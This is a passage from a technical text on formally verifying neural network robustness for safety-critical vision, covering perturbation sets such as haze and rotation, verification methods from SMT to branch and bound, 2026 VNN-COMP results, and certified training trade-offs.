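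When one number determines every pixel of the perturbed image, the possible images form a curve in the space of images. For haze, the curve is a straight line, which a verifier for ReLU networks can handle exactly. Paterson and colleagues gave the verifier Marabou an image, a haze colour and a maximum density, and checked whether any density up to the maximum made another class score at least as high as the correct one. They verified only haze this way, and tested blur and contrast at individual settings.

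One experiment tested two small networks, 1A and 1B, on 30 images of a speed-limit sign. For each image, it measured the smallest ℓ∞ change and the thinnest haze that caused an error. The two measures can give conflicting results, as two of the images show.

| Image | Smallest ℓ∞ change, 1A | Smallest ℓ∞ change, 1B | Thinnest haze, 1A | Thinnest haze, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
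| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |

On image 4, network 1B looks three times as robust as 1A under ℓ∞, but 1A withstands more haze. On image 114, the two are equally robust under ℓ∞, but 1A withstands twice as much haze. The value 0.002 is about half a brightness level, which is smaller than the smallest change an ordinary digital image can record.

A second experiment, on small photographs of animals and vehicles, gives a good reason to prove robustness to haze instead of just testing it. Paterson and colleagues tested densities by binary search, which starts at 0.5 and halves the interval each time. For one photograph of a truck, the search reported the first error at a density of 0.365, but Marabou found one at 0.0723. The network labelled the truck a car in light haze, got it right again at 0.18, and labelled it a bird at 0.365. The search had skipped the lower densities because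 binary search relies on the assumption that a network that is correct at one density is correct at all lower ones.

Pei and colleagues avoid that assumption by checking every distinct image. A rotation angle can take infinitely many values, but pixel positions and colours are whole numbers, so most tiny changes of angle produce the same picture. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, checking all rotations of up to 2 degrees either way requires testing at most 95,496 angles. Their tool, VeriVis, runs the model on each image. It needs no access to the model's weights, so they could apply it to five commercial image-recognition services as well as to ten neural networks, four of which steered cars.

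The experiments covered twelve transformations, including rotation, occlusion, brightness and several kinds of smoothing. In the largest experiment, on 100,000 images, the network MobileNet classified 70.7% correctly. Only 28.5% of the images kept the network's original label under every tested setting of a median filter, which smooths an image. The average for this and three other simple transformations was 31.7%.

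Not all of these failures matter for safety. One of the four transformations, reflection, included turning the image upside down, and cars rarely need to recognise upside-down signs. The guarantee also depends on how the software rotates an image. VeriVis moves each pixel to the nearest whole position, whereas a tilted camera would blend neighbouring parts of the scene.

Checking every image takes much more computation when several changes combine, because the number of settings multiplies. For tree ensembles, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani instead compute a range of values for each pixel. In their example, a pixel takes the values 6, 2, 3, 1 and 4 as the image rotates step by step, so its range is 1 to 6. A change in lighting of up to 1 widens the range to 0 to 7. The ranges for all the pixels form a box, which they pass to a verifier for tree ensembles. The models they examined often failed,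 even after training on images altered in similar ways.

A box of this kind contains many images that no rotation could produce, so a counterexample may be one of them. The box may also miss some rotated images, because its ranges come from a limited number of steps and a pixel could leave its range between two of them.

Verifying robustness to camera movement requires a model of the scene. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of indoor rooms to calculate how each pixel changes as a robot's camera moves. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools proved 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples in 6. But the movements were tiny, such as a shift of 0.00001 m or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. Any real robot vibrates more than that, so these proofs provide little evidence about driving one, even though the perturbation models a physical movement.

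When a change has no simple formula, researchers can train a generative model, a network that produces altered versions of an image from a few control numbers, and connect it to the classifier. The verifier then treats the two as a single network and checks all control numbers within a ball. In the competition's benchmark of slanted handwritten digits, the best tools proved 64 cases and found counterexamples in the remaining 8. These proofs cover only the images the generator produces, not any real kind of slant it never learned, so somebody has to check the generator separately.

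### Changes that people can see through

A physical formula doesn't determine how much haze or frost to include. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) base the amount on human performance. Vision components often take over tasks that people used to do, so a change that doesn't affect people's answers shouldn't affect the component's either.

To choose the transformations, they used a checklist of 1,470 ways computer vision can go wrong and kept the 954 that could apply to a single image. They ended up with eight, including frost, blur and brightness. They needed a common scale because the same setting can ruin one image and improve another. Their measure of visual change is 0 if the change is invisible or makes the image clearer. Otherwise it is 1 minus a standard score for how much of the original's visual information survives.

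About 2,000 people viewed images for 0.2 seconds each and decided whether each one showed a car. Hu and colleagues sorted the answers by visual change and looked for the point at which people's accuracy dropped significantly. For frost, this happened at a visual change of 0.84. They therefore require a model's accuracy on images with frost up to 0.84 to be at least as high as on the original images. A second requirement compares the model's answers before and after the change, so it can be checked without correct labels.

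None of the 13 image classifiers checked met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some came close. With added noise, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 99.1%. Others lost much more accuracy, including one that dropped from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed.

The thresholds are reported to two decimal places, but they depend on how the experiment was run. A smaller experiment would have missed some drops in accuracy and so produced more generous limits. Participants saw each image for only 0.2 seconds, while a driver watches a road for longer. The limits also don't carry over to other kinds of images. For frost, the limit was 0.61 on a set of very small pictures. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that different images need a new experiment, and that they treated all strengths of a transformation as equally likely, which may not suit a car in the tropics.

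Their requirements concern average accuracy, so they checked them by sampling. To get a property that a verifier can prove, engineers could use the human data to set the maximum density in DeepCert's haze formula, then require the correct class at every density up to that maximum. This would be stricter than the human standard, because the participants also made some mistakes within the tolerated range.

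### Are norm balls the right choice?

Most verification research still uses norm balls, for good reasons. A norm and a radius define the set completely, so two teams can check the same claim and compare their models. Verifiers can use these sets directly, without a model of fog or an experiment on people. A ball also covers every small change whatever its cause, including combinations that nobody thought to model. For some inputs, it has a clear physical meaning too. Paterson and colleagues criticise norm balls for images but accept them for ACAS Xu, where a small change in an input is a small change in an aircraft's speed or course.

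The objection to norm balls is that, for images, they have little to do with the conditions that cause accidents. The haze experiment is good evidence for this, although it covers only a few dozen images and two small networks. An engineer who chose between those networks by their ℓ∞ results on image 4 would pick the one that fails sooner in haze.

Defenders of norm balls can reply that physical perturbation sets also match real conditions imperfectly. DeepCert, for example, models haze as uniform, although real fog thickens with distance. Its perturbation set is also so narrow that it excludes the same haze with a little sensor noise added. A proof could therefore hold for the set even though a nearly identical real image causes an error.

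Both sides are right about the other's weakness, and engineers can combine the two kinds of set:

x′ = (1 − h)x + hC + d, with 0 ≤ h ≤ p and |dᵢ| ≤ δ for every pixel value i.

Here p is the densest haze in the operational design domain, and d allows for sensor noise of up to δ. The formula is still linear in h and d, so verifiers that can handle haze can in principle handle this set too. Proofs will be harder because the set is larger. Like any set around a test image, this set covers only a tiny part of the domain.

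A reviewer can judge a chosen set by asking what physical event would take an input outside it. For the altitude box, it would take a sensor error of more than 50 m, and engineers can estimate how often that happens. For a ball of radius 8/255 around a picture of a road, a passing cloud would change the picture enough to take it outside the ball.

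## Verifying a neural network

Once engineers have chosen a perturbation set P and an output condition, a verifier has to check that condition for every input in the set. For a classifier, this amounts to finding the lowest margin:

m* = minimum of m(x′) over all x′ in P.

If m* is positive, the required class scores highest on every input in P, so the property holds. Otherwise, some input in P produces a tie or a wrong class. An attack runs the network on particular inputs, so the lowest margin it finds is an upper bound on m*. A verifier calculates a lower bound on m*. If that lower bound is positive, the property is proved, even if the exact value of m* is unknown.

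A very small network is enough to show how the main methods work. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere from −1 to 1, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), margin = c − h₁ − h₂,

where c is a constant. The inputs form an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around (0, 0).

Each neuron is either active, passing its positive input through unchanged, or inactive, outputting zero. If both are active, their outputs add up to 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is active, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, again at most 2. If neither is active, the sum is 0. The lowest margin is therefore c − 2, which is 1.5 when c = 3.5 and 0.5 when c = 2.5. The property holds in both cases, but some methods can't prove it.

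### Why the problem is hard

Checking every combination of active and inactive neurons works for two neurons, but 50 neurons have more than a quadrillion combinations. Image classifiers have many thousands of neurons.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check, but finding one is as hard as a large family of famous search problems. No known method for any of these problems avoids exponential running time in the worst case, so a shortcut that works for every network is unlikely.

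The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the puzzle is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the number of true parts in this clause is t = A + B + (1 − C). A neuron can then compute

1 − ReLU(1 − t),

which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. Adding up these values shows whether all the clauses hold. The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so a second group of neurons has to detect those. For example, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle.

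One benchmark in the 2026 verification competition consists of 100 networks built in this way, from formulas with 2 to 100 variables. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all of them, so NP-completeness doesn't make every case slow. The difficulty depends mostly on how many neurons can be either active or inactive within the perturbation set. Researchers call the other neurons stable. In the small network, if the inputs stay within 0.1 of (0.6, 0.2), both neurons are always active, so the margin is c − 2x₁ and its lowest value is c − 1.4. A smaller perturbation set usually makes more neurons stable, so the same network can be easy to verify at one epsilon and infeasible at a slightly larger one.

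Another benchmark, Relusplitter, tests this directly, using networks rewritten to compute the same function with fewer stable neurons. The two best tools still solved all 120 cases, but the third-placed tool in the competition solved only 94.

### Encoding the network exactly

Urban and Miné sort most verification methods for neural networks into three families: SMT solving, optimisation and abstract interpretation. Methods in the first two can describe a ReLU network exactly.

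An SMT solver searches for values that satisfy a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. To verify a property, engineers give it the conditions for a counterexample. For the small network with c = 2.5, these are:

- −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂
- h₁ = max(0, z₁) and h₂ = max(0, z₂)
- h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2.5

If no values satisfy them all, no counterexample exists and the property is proved.

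Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, extends the simplex method for linear conditions. It starts by letting the ReLU conditions fail. For example, it might set both inputs to 0 and both outputs to 1.25, which satisfies everything except the third line. It then repairs one neuron at a time. Raising z₁ and z₂ to 1.25 would require x₁ = 1.25, which is outside the allowed range. When repairs to a neuron keep failing, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. In this network, every case ends in a contradiction because h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 2. Splitting only when necessary saves a great deal of work because many neurons never need a split.

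Optimisation methods look for the lowest margin itself. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) allows linear conditions and variables that must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019) used it to verify networks by giving each unstable neuron a switch a, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. Both neurons here have inputs between −2 and 2, so the conditions for each are

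h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2a, h ≤ z + 2(1 − a).

These conditions force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. A solver that minimises c − h₁ − h₂ under them gets the exact minimum, c − 2.

MILP solvers first let each switch take any value from 0 to 1, because that problem is much easier. For c = 2.5, the lowest margin is then −0.5, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 with both switches at 0.75. A real neuron's switch must be either 0 or 1, so the solver then tries those values. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of switches, and α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, uses MILP only for smaller networks.

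### Interval bounds

Abstract interpretation replaces exact values with a simpler set that is sure to contain them. Urban and Miné explain that anything true of the larger set is also true of the original program, so the method is sound. But it can raise a false alarm if the larger set contains values that the program never produces.

The simplest way to bound a network's outputs is to compute an interval for each neuron. Suppose each input xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, the verifier uses lᵢ where the weight is positive and uᵢ where it is negative, and it does the opposite to find the highest. ReLU then replaces any negative end of the interval with zero. The verifier repeats this for each layer, which takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

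In the small network, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 2. The margin is therefore at least c − 4. With c = 3.5, this lower bound is −0.5, so the method fails to prove a property that is true.

The bound is too low because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent, even though they depend on the same inputs. h₁ can reach 2 only when x₂ = 1, and h₂ can reach 2 only when x₂ = −1, but the bound allows both at once. These errors build up with each layer of a deep network, so interval bounds rarely prove anything about a network that wasn't trained to be verified with them.

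### Linear bounds

A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. CROWN (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) and DeepPoly (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) both do this by placing each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. If the neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the upper line is

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

This line meets the ReLU function at both ends of the interval and lies above it in between. In the small network, l = −2 and u = 2, so the line is z/2 + 1. Then

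h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2.

The two x₂ terms cancel, which they could not do with intervals. Since x₁ is at most 1, the sum is at most 3 and the margin is at least c − 3. This proves the property for c = 3.5, where the bound is +0.5, but still not for c = 2.5, where it is −0.5.

For deeper networks, the verifier works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron with one of its lines until only the inputs remain. It uses the upper line for a neuron that lowers the margin and the lower line for one that raises it. The lower line is ReLU(z) ≥ αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

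The choice of α can decide whether a proof succeeds. Suppose a network with the same two neurons had the margin h₁ + h₂ − 1.5x₁ + 0.2. Using the same α for both neurons gives

margin ≥ (2α − 1.5)x₁ + 0.2.

With α = 0 the lowest value is −1.3, and with α = 1 it is −0.3. With α = 0.75, x₁ cancels out and the bound is +0.2, which completes the proof. The α-CROWN method searches for good slopes automatically by repeatedly adjusting them in small steps to raise the bound.

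### Branch and bound

When linear bounds fail, a verifier can split the problem into cases and calculate a new bound for each. This is called branch and bound. With c = 2.5, the small network needs two splits:

1. Without any split, the bound is −0.5.
2. The verifier splits on the sign of x₁ + x₂. If it is negative, h₁ = 0 and only h₂ needs a line. The bound is +0.5, so this case is proved.
3. If x₁ + x₂ is positive, h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂, but the line for h₂ is still too loose. The bound stays at −0.5.
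4. The verifier splits this second case on the sign of x₁ − x₂. Both neurons are now exactly linear, and the bound is +0.5 in each half.

The three proved cases cover every input, so the property holds everywhere. The verifier never had to split the case where x₁ + x₂ is negative, which is how branch and bound avoids checking every combination of neurons.

| Method | Lower bound, c = 3.5 | Lower bound, c = 2.5 |
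|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Linear bounds | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Linear bounds with both neurons split | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Exact lowest margin | +1.5 | +0.5 |

A verifier can also split the inputs. Cutting the square of inputs into four quarters raises the linear bound for c = 2.5 from −0.5 to 0, so the proof would need more cuts. Input splitting works well for networks with few inputs. For a 32 × 32 colour image, halving the range of every input once would create 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

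Each split also supplies a condition that can tighten the bound. When both neurons are inactive, the margin from the earlier example, h₁ + h₂ − 1.5x₁ + 0.2, becomes 0.2 − 1.5x₁, which can be as low as −1.3 over the whole square. But z₁ and z₂ are both negative or zero in this case, so adding 0.75z₁ + 0.75z₂ cannot raise the margin. The added terms equal 1.5x₁ and cancel the −1.5x₁, leaving a lower bound of 0.2. The β-CROWN method adds such terms automatically and searches for the best multipliers, called β, so it can use the split conditions without solving a separate linear program for each case.

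α,β-CROWN combines both methods and runs many cases at once on a graphics processor. It also adds cutting planes, which are extra conditions that rule out impossible combinations of neurons. For a ReLU network, the method is complete in principle, because the problem becomes exactly linear once every unstable neuron has been split. In practice, the time limit often comes first.

### The 2026 competition

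The best public evidence of how well these methods work comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition whose organisers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost. In 2026, its regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 cases in total. Ladner and colleagues define a case as a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gained 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for a timeout and no bonus for speed, and it lost 150 points for an incorrect answer. The organisers then scaled the points on each benchmark so that the best tool got 100, which made 2,400 the highest possible total.

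The benchmarks include classifiers for images, text and malware, a small object detector, aircraft and vehicle controllers, and networks that plan the flow of electricity through a power grid. The time limit per case ranged from 20 seconds for text to about 20 minutes for the largest image classifier.

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | No correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |
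| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 265 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 694 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 736 |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,822 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that attacks the network and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Simple attacks are therefore good at finding errors, but most proofs needed more than linear bounds. On one benchmark of malware classifiers, though, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 cases, so it makes sense to try a simple method first.

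Vibecheck's second place is remarkable because two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It gave no incorrect answers in the regular track.

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the cases, but this figure depends heavily on which cases the organisers included. Nearly a third came from one benchmark of tiny text classifiers, which the two best tools solved completely. Other benchmarks were harder than ordinary use would be. The designers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark, which uses small colour photographs in 100 classes, removed images that basic CROWN could already verify. α,β-CROWN's own developers proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, and teams chose their tools' settings. An engineer with an unfamiliar network may therefore get worse results.

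Most timeouts occurred on image networks. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN proved 127 cases, found counterexamples in 33 and left 40 unresolved. It also left unresolved 22 of 60 difficult cases from classifiers trained to be verifiable, which the next section discusses.

Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, were even harder to verify. The benchmark's two networks had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of unaltered images correctly. With an epsilon of 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 cases. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, in about one second each. The competition accepts a proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, so its 77 extra proofs need independent confirmation.

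### Progress since 2025

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report top scores of 1566.9 for α,β-CROWN, 1430.2 for NeuralSAT and 1228.4 for PyRAT. The maximum was 1,600 across 16 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN scored about 98% of the maximum in both years. The scores compare tools with each other, so a steady score doesn't mean that progress stopped. The number of cases solved on the same benchmark is a better measure of progress.

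| Benchmark | Cases | Solved by α,β-CROWN, 2025 | Solved by α,β-CROWN, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 200 | 129 | 160 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 200 | 175 | 177 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 125 | 123 |
| Power-grid networks | 69 | 63 | 68 |
| YOLO object detector | 72 | 61 | 66 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The large gain on CIFAR-100 is probably a real improvement, but the small differences elsewhere may come from the test cases, which were not identical in the two years. One VGG16 case had a counterexample in 2025, and none did in 2026. Some other tools improved much more. PyRAT, for example, went from 40 proofs to 163 out of 194 on networks for databases and video streaming.

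The properties have also become more varied. The competition's older file format could describe a property that compares two runs of the same network, such as monotonicity, only if engineers built the comparison into the network itself. A new version released in 2026 can describe these properties directly. The first monotonicity benchmark to use it had 50 cases based on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and four tools found a counterexample in every case.

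### Which networks are practical to verify

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One benchmark contains networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools solved all 32 cases. For networks with a few physical inputs, engineers can often check a rule over a large input region within seconds or minutes.

VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is the largest network in the competition. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 cases, most in 9 to 26 seconds. The last three took about 18 minutes each, close to the time limit, and Vibecheck solved only one of them.

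These results are only limited evidence that verification works for full-sized image classifiers, because the properties range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. If only one pixel can change, most neurons are stable and the proof is easy, but it covers very little of the variation a camera would record. A claim that a tool has "verified VGG16" is meaningless unless it states how many pixels may change and by how much. Eighteen cases are also too few to show how often proofs would succeed on other images.

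The YOLO benchmark is closer to a safety function, because cars need to detect objects as well as classify them. The original YOLO network finds objects in an image and draws boxes around them. The benchmark's designers replaced most of it with a much smaller network that takes 52 × 52 pixel images and predicts five boxes for each of 169 grid cells. The property requires at least one box to keep predicting the same object with enough confidence under every permitted change to the image.

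α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 cases, usually in about two seconds, and no tool solved the other six. But the property, as Ladner and colleagues describe it, doesn't limit false detections elsewhere in the image. It also applies to the network's raw output, before any software combines overlapping boxes. Hawkins's stop-sign requirement asks for the correct location of a sign, so this proof would support only part of it. And a high-definition frame has more than 700 times as many input values as these images.

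Tools can now settle most cases for image classifiers with a few million parameters, provided the images and the changes to them are small. On TinyImageNet, whose images are 64 × 64 pixels, α,β-CROWN settled 177 of 200 cases within the 100-second limit. Counterexamples typically took just over one second to find, while many proofs took 20 to 40 seconds.

How well verifiers work also depends on the type of network. One benchmark uses traffic-sign classifiers with weights restricted to +1 and −1, which suit cheap hardware. Their accuracy on German road signs ranged from 82% to 96%. No tool proved robustness in any of the 45 cases, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36. Engineers who plan to verify a network should therefore test a verifier on a prototype before they finalize the design.

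### What to do with each result

A result of "proved" applies to one network file, one perturbation set and one output condition. Engineers should keep all three with the tool's version and settings so that a reviewer can repeat the run. They should also check that the property file states the condition they meant to prove. In the competition's format, this file describes a counterexample, and the tool reports a proof if no input matches the description. For a classifier, the file has to list every wrong class that could win. If it leaves one out, a sound verifier can report a proof even though the network chooses that class for some input in the perturbation set.

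A simple check is to enlarge the perturbation set until the property must be false and confirm that the verifier then finds a counterexample. For important properties, a second tool that uses a different method can catch errors in the first. (Wrong verdicts do occur, and a later section deals with them.)

If the verifier reports a counterexample, engineers should first run that input through the deployed software. The competition's organisers similarly check that the input lies inside the permitted set and then run the network on it themselves. Some inputs lie so close to a decision boundary that rounding differences between computers change the answer. Engineers should not dismiss these as harmless, because the network has almost no margin for error there.

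A confirmed counterexample disproves the property. Engineers then use the hazard analysis to judge how serious the error is, and check whether the changed input could occur in use. If it could and the error is dangerous, they have to retrain the network or change the system around it. Adding this one input to the training data isn't enough, since other counterexamples may lie nearby. If the input couldn't occur, they can choose a more realistic perturbation set, but they should justify it on physical grounds and verify every case again. Reducing epsilon just until the counterexample disappears would exclude the error from the test without correcting it.

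A negative lower bound does not prove that a property is false. Interval bounds gave −0.5 for the small network with c = 3.5, although its true lowest margin was 1.5. If a tool reports "unknown" or runs out of time, the property may be true or false. Engineers can try a stronger attack, a tighter method or a longer time limit. The three slow VGG16 proofs show that a longer limit sometimes works, but because of exponential growth, ten times as much time may settle only a few more cases. Engineers can also divide the perturbation set into parts and verify each separately, which proves the original claim if the parts cover the whole set.

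Results should include any remaining timeouts. Of the 200 CIFAR-100 cases, α,β-CROWN proved the property in 63.5%, found counterexamples in 16.5% and timed out on the other 20%, so the property holds in between 63.5% and 83.5% of them. Leaving out the timeouts would raise the proved share to 79% (127 of 160), but a safety argument should use 63.5%.

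## Training for provable robustness, and randomised smoothing

When a verifier finds counterexamples around many test images, or mostly times out, engineers can change the model. Certified training produces a network that is easier to verify. Randomised smoothing keeps an existing network but runs it on many noisy copies of each input and returns the most common prediction.

Adversarial training, an older remedy, attacks each training image and trains the network on the altered version. The resulting networks resist attacks much better but remain hard to verify. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, give an example from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One adversarially trained network withstood attacks with an epsilon of 4/255 on 57.7% of images. The highest proportion for which robustness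 had been proved at the time was 9.54%, on shrunken images with an epsilon of 1/255.

### The loss on a worst-case bound

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For two classes and a margin m, the usual loss is

ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ),

which is close to zero when m is large and positive. Ordinary training uses the margin at the original input. To make a network robust, engineers would like to use the lowest margin in the perturbation set, but calculating it exactly is as hard as complete verification. An attack gives a loss that may be too low, and a verifier's lower bound on the margin gives one that is never too low:

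adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ verified loss.

The two-neuron network from the previous section, with c = 3.5, has a margin of 3.5 at the centre of its perturbation set. Its lowest margin over the set is 1.5, but interval bounds prove only that the margin is at least −0.5. The ordinary loss is therefore 0.03, the worst-case loss 0.20 and the verified loss 0.97.

Certified training reduces the verified loss, usually with interval bounds. To see what this does, suppose x₂ has an adjustable weight w in both neurons:

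h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + wx₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − wx₂).

The original network has w = 1. For any w from 0 to 1, the true lowest margin is c − 2 = 1.5, but the interval bound is c − 2 − 2w. Lowering w to 0.5 raises the bound from −0.5 to +0.5, which proves the property, but the network is no more robust because its true lowest margin hasn't changed. At w = 0 the bound is exact, but the network no longer uses x₂, so it loses accuracy if x₂ helps to tell the classes apart. In practice, certified training usually makes networks both more robust and easier to verify.

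The full procedure has five steps:

1. Train briefly on the ordinary loss.
2. Raise epsilon gradually from 0 to its target. Starting at the full value makes training unstable.
3. For each training image, carry the intervals through the layers, find the lowest possible margin against every other class and calculate the verified loss.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss, and repeat.
5. Run a complete verifier on the finished network.

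Only the last step proves anything about the finished network. A low loss during training is not a certificate for new images.

Networks trained with bounds tighter than interval bounds are often worse than those trained with interval bounds. De Palma and colleagues explain that tighter bounds make the loss harder to minimise. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) adds that interval training makes the interval bounds tighter, as lowering w did in the example. Training methods that don't use intervals lack this effect.

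### Mixed losses

Training on the verified loss alone restricts the network heavily. The method behind the most recent competition networks, MTL-IBP, mixes it with the adversarial loss (the name stands for multi-task learning with interval bound propagation):

loss = (1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × verified loss.

This is adversarial training when α = 0 and pure interval training when α = 1. If an attack finds the worst point in the small example, the loss is 0.59 with α = 0.5 and 0.21 with α = 0.01.

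The best α depends on epsilon. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, De Palma and colleagues found that the best α was near 0.5 at an epsilon of 8/255, but between 0.001 and 0.01 at 2/255. Branch and bound works better on small perturbation sets, so training doesn't have to make the network as easy to verify. De Palma and colleagues also found that the mixture closest to the true worst-case loss didn't necessarily give the best network, so engineers have to find α by trial.

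A competing method, SABR, applies interval bounds to a small box around an adversarial example instead of the whole perturbation set. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared the methods after tuning each automatically. At small epsilons, SABR generally had higher ordinary accuracy, while MTL-IBP reached the highest certified accuracy.

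### Current accuracies

For the 2026 verification competition, Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the results. CNN-7 is a standard seven-layer network for this research, and the wide version has more neurons in each layer. Accuracies are lower on TinyImageNet because it has 200 classes.

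| Images and epsilon (ℓ∞) | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

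The timeouts make the first two rows hard to compare. If robustness holds in every case that timed out, CNN-7 is correct and robust on 72.62% of images and the wide network on 74.61%. The wide network could therefore be more robust, despite its lower certified accuracy. Its 1,433 timeouts alone took about 400 hours of computation.

Verification with a shorter time limit often gives nearly the same results. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds, the verification time for their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208, and the same networks still offered the best trade-offs. They recommend training networks that are quick to verify rather than using longer runs to prove a few more cases.

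Every certified training method trades standard accuracy against certified accuracy, so it is hard to tell which method is better from a single pair of figures. On TinyImageNet, one of Kaulen and colleagues' networks had a standard accuracy of 39.75% and a certified accuracy of 30.67%. Compared with the competition's CNN-7, its standard accuracy was about 1.5 points lower and its certified accuracy almost 3 points higher. Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing methods by their whole set of best trade-offs, known as a Pareto front.

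By that standard, progress at 8/255 has stalled. Kaulen and colleagues tuned the basic interval method from 2019 and reached 50.98% standard and 35.35% certified accuracy, while their comparable MTL-IBP network reached 54.18% and 35.27%. SortNet, a specialised architecture, reached 54.84% and 40.39% in De Palma and colleagues' comparison, but it does worse than MTL-IBP at 2/255.

Many published figures are also too high because researchers in this field commonly use the test images to choose their training settings. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate images instead, the trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse. Engineers should measure both accuracies on images that played no part in training or tuning.

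The loss of accuracy depends strongly on the task. Black-and-white digits remain distinguishable under changes that would ruin a photograph. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Kaulen and colleagues reached 98.66% standard accuracy and 93.73% certified accuracy with an epsilon of 0.3, nearly a third of the brightness range.

### What the lost accuracy means for a safety requirement

Most inputs in use are not adversarial, so a loss of ordinary accuracy can violate a requirement such as Pai's limit of 12.4% missed images for the aircraft braking system. The CIFAR-10 network certified at 2/255 misclassifies 16.46% of unaltered images. If a sign detector missed the sign in that share of images, independently in each image, Pai's voting rule would miss about 1.2 signs in 1,000, six times the target. At the 42.81% error rate of the 8/255 network, it would miss about one sign in five.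 A real detector should do better, because recognising one kind of sign is easier than sorting photographs into ten classes. But the engineers would still have to show that it meets the limit after certified training, whatever its certified accuracy.

The value of this trade depends on how often worst-case changes occur. Suppose an ordinary network misclassifies 5% of unaltered images and every image an attacker has altered. The network certified at 2/255 misclassifies 16.46% of unaltered images and at most 33.96% of altered ones, so it is guaranteed to make fewer errors overall only if more than about 15% of all images are altered. For the network certified at 8/255, that threshold is about 52%.

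Sensor noise almost never produces a worst-case change, so these shares are realistic only if somebody is attacking the system. If the hazard analysis includes no attacker, certified training on photographs may well increase the risk. Certified training is easier to justify when errors on altered inputs do much more harm than other errors, or when the inputs are a few physical quantities and the network loses little accuracy.

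### Randomised smoothing

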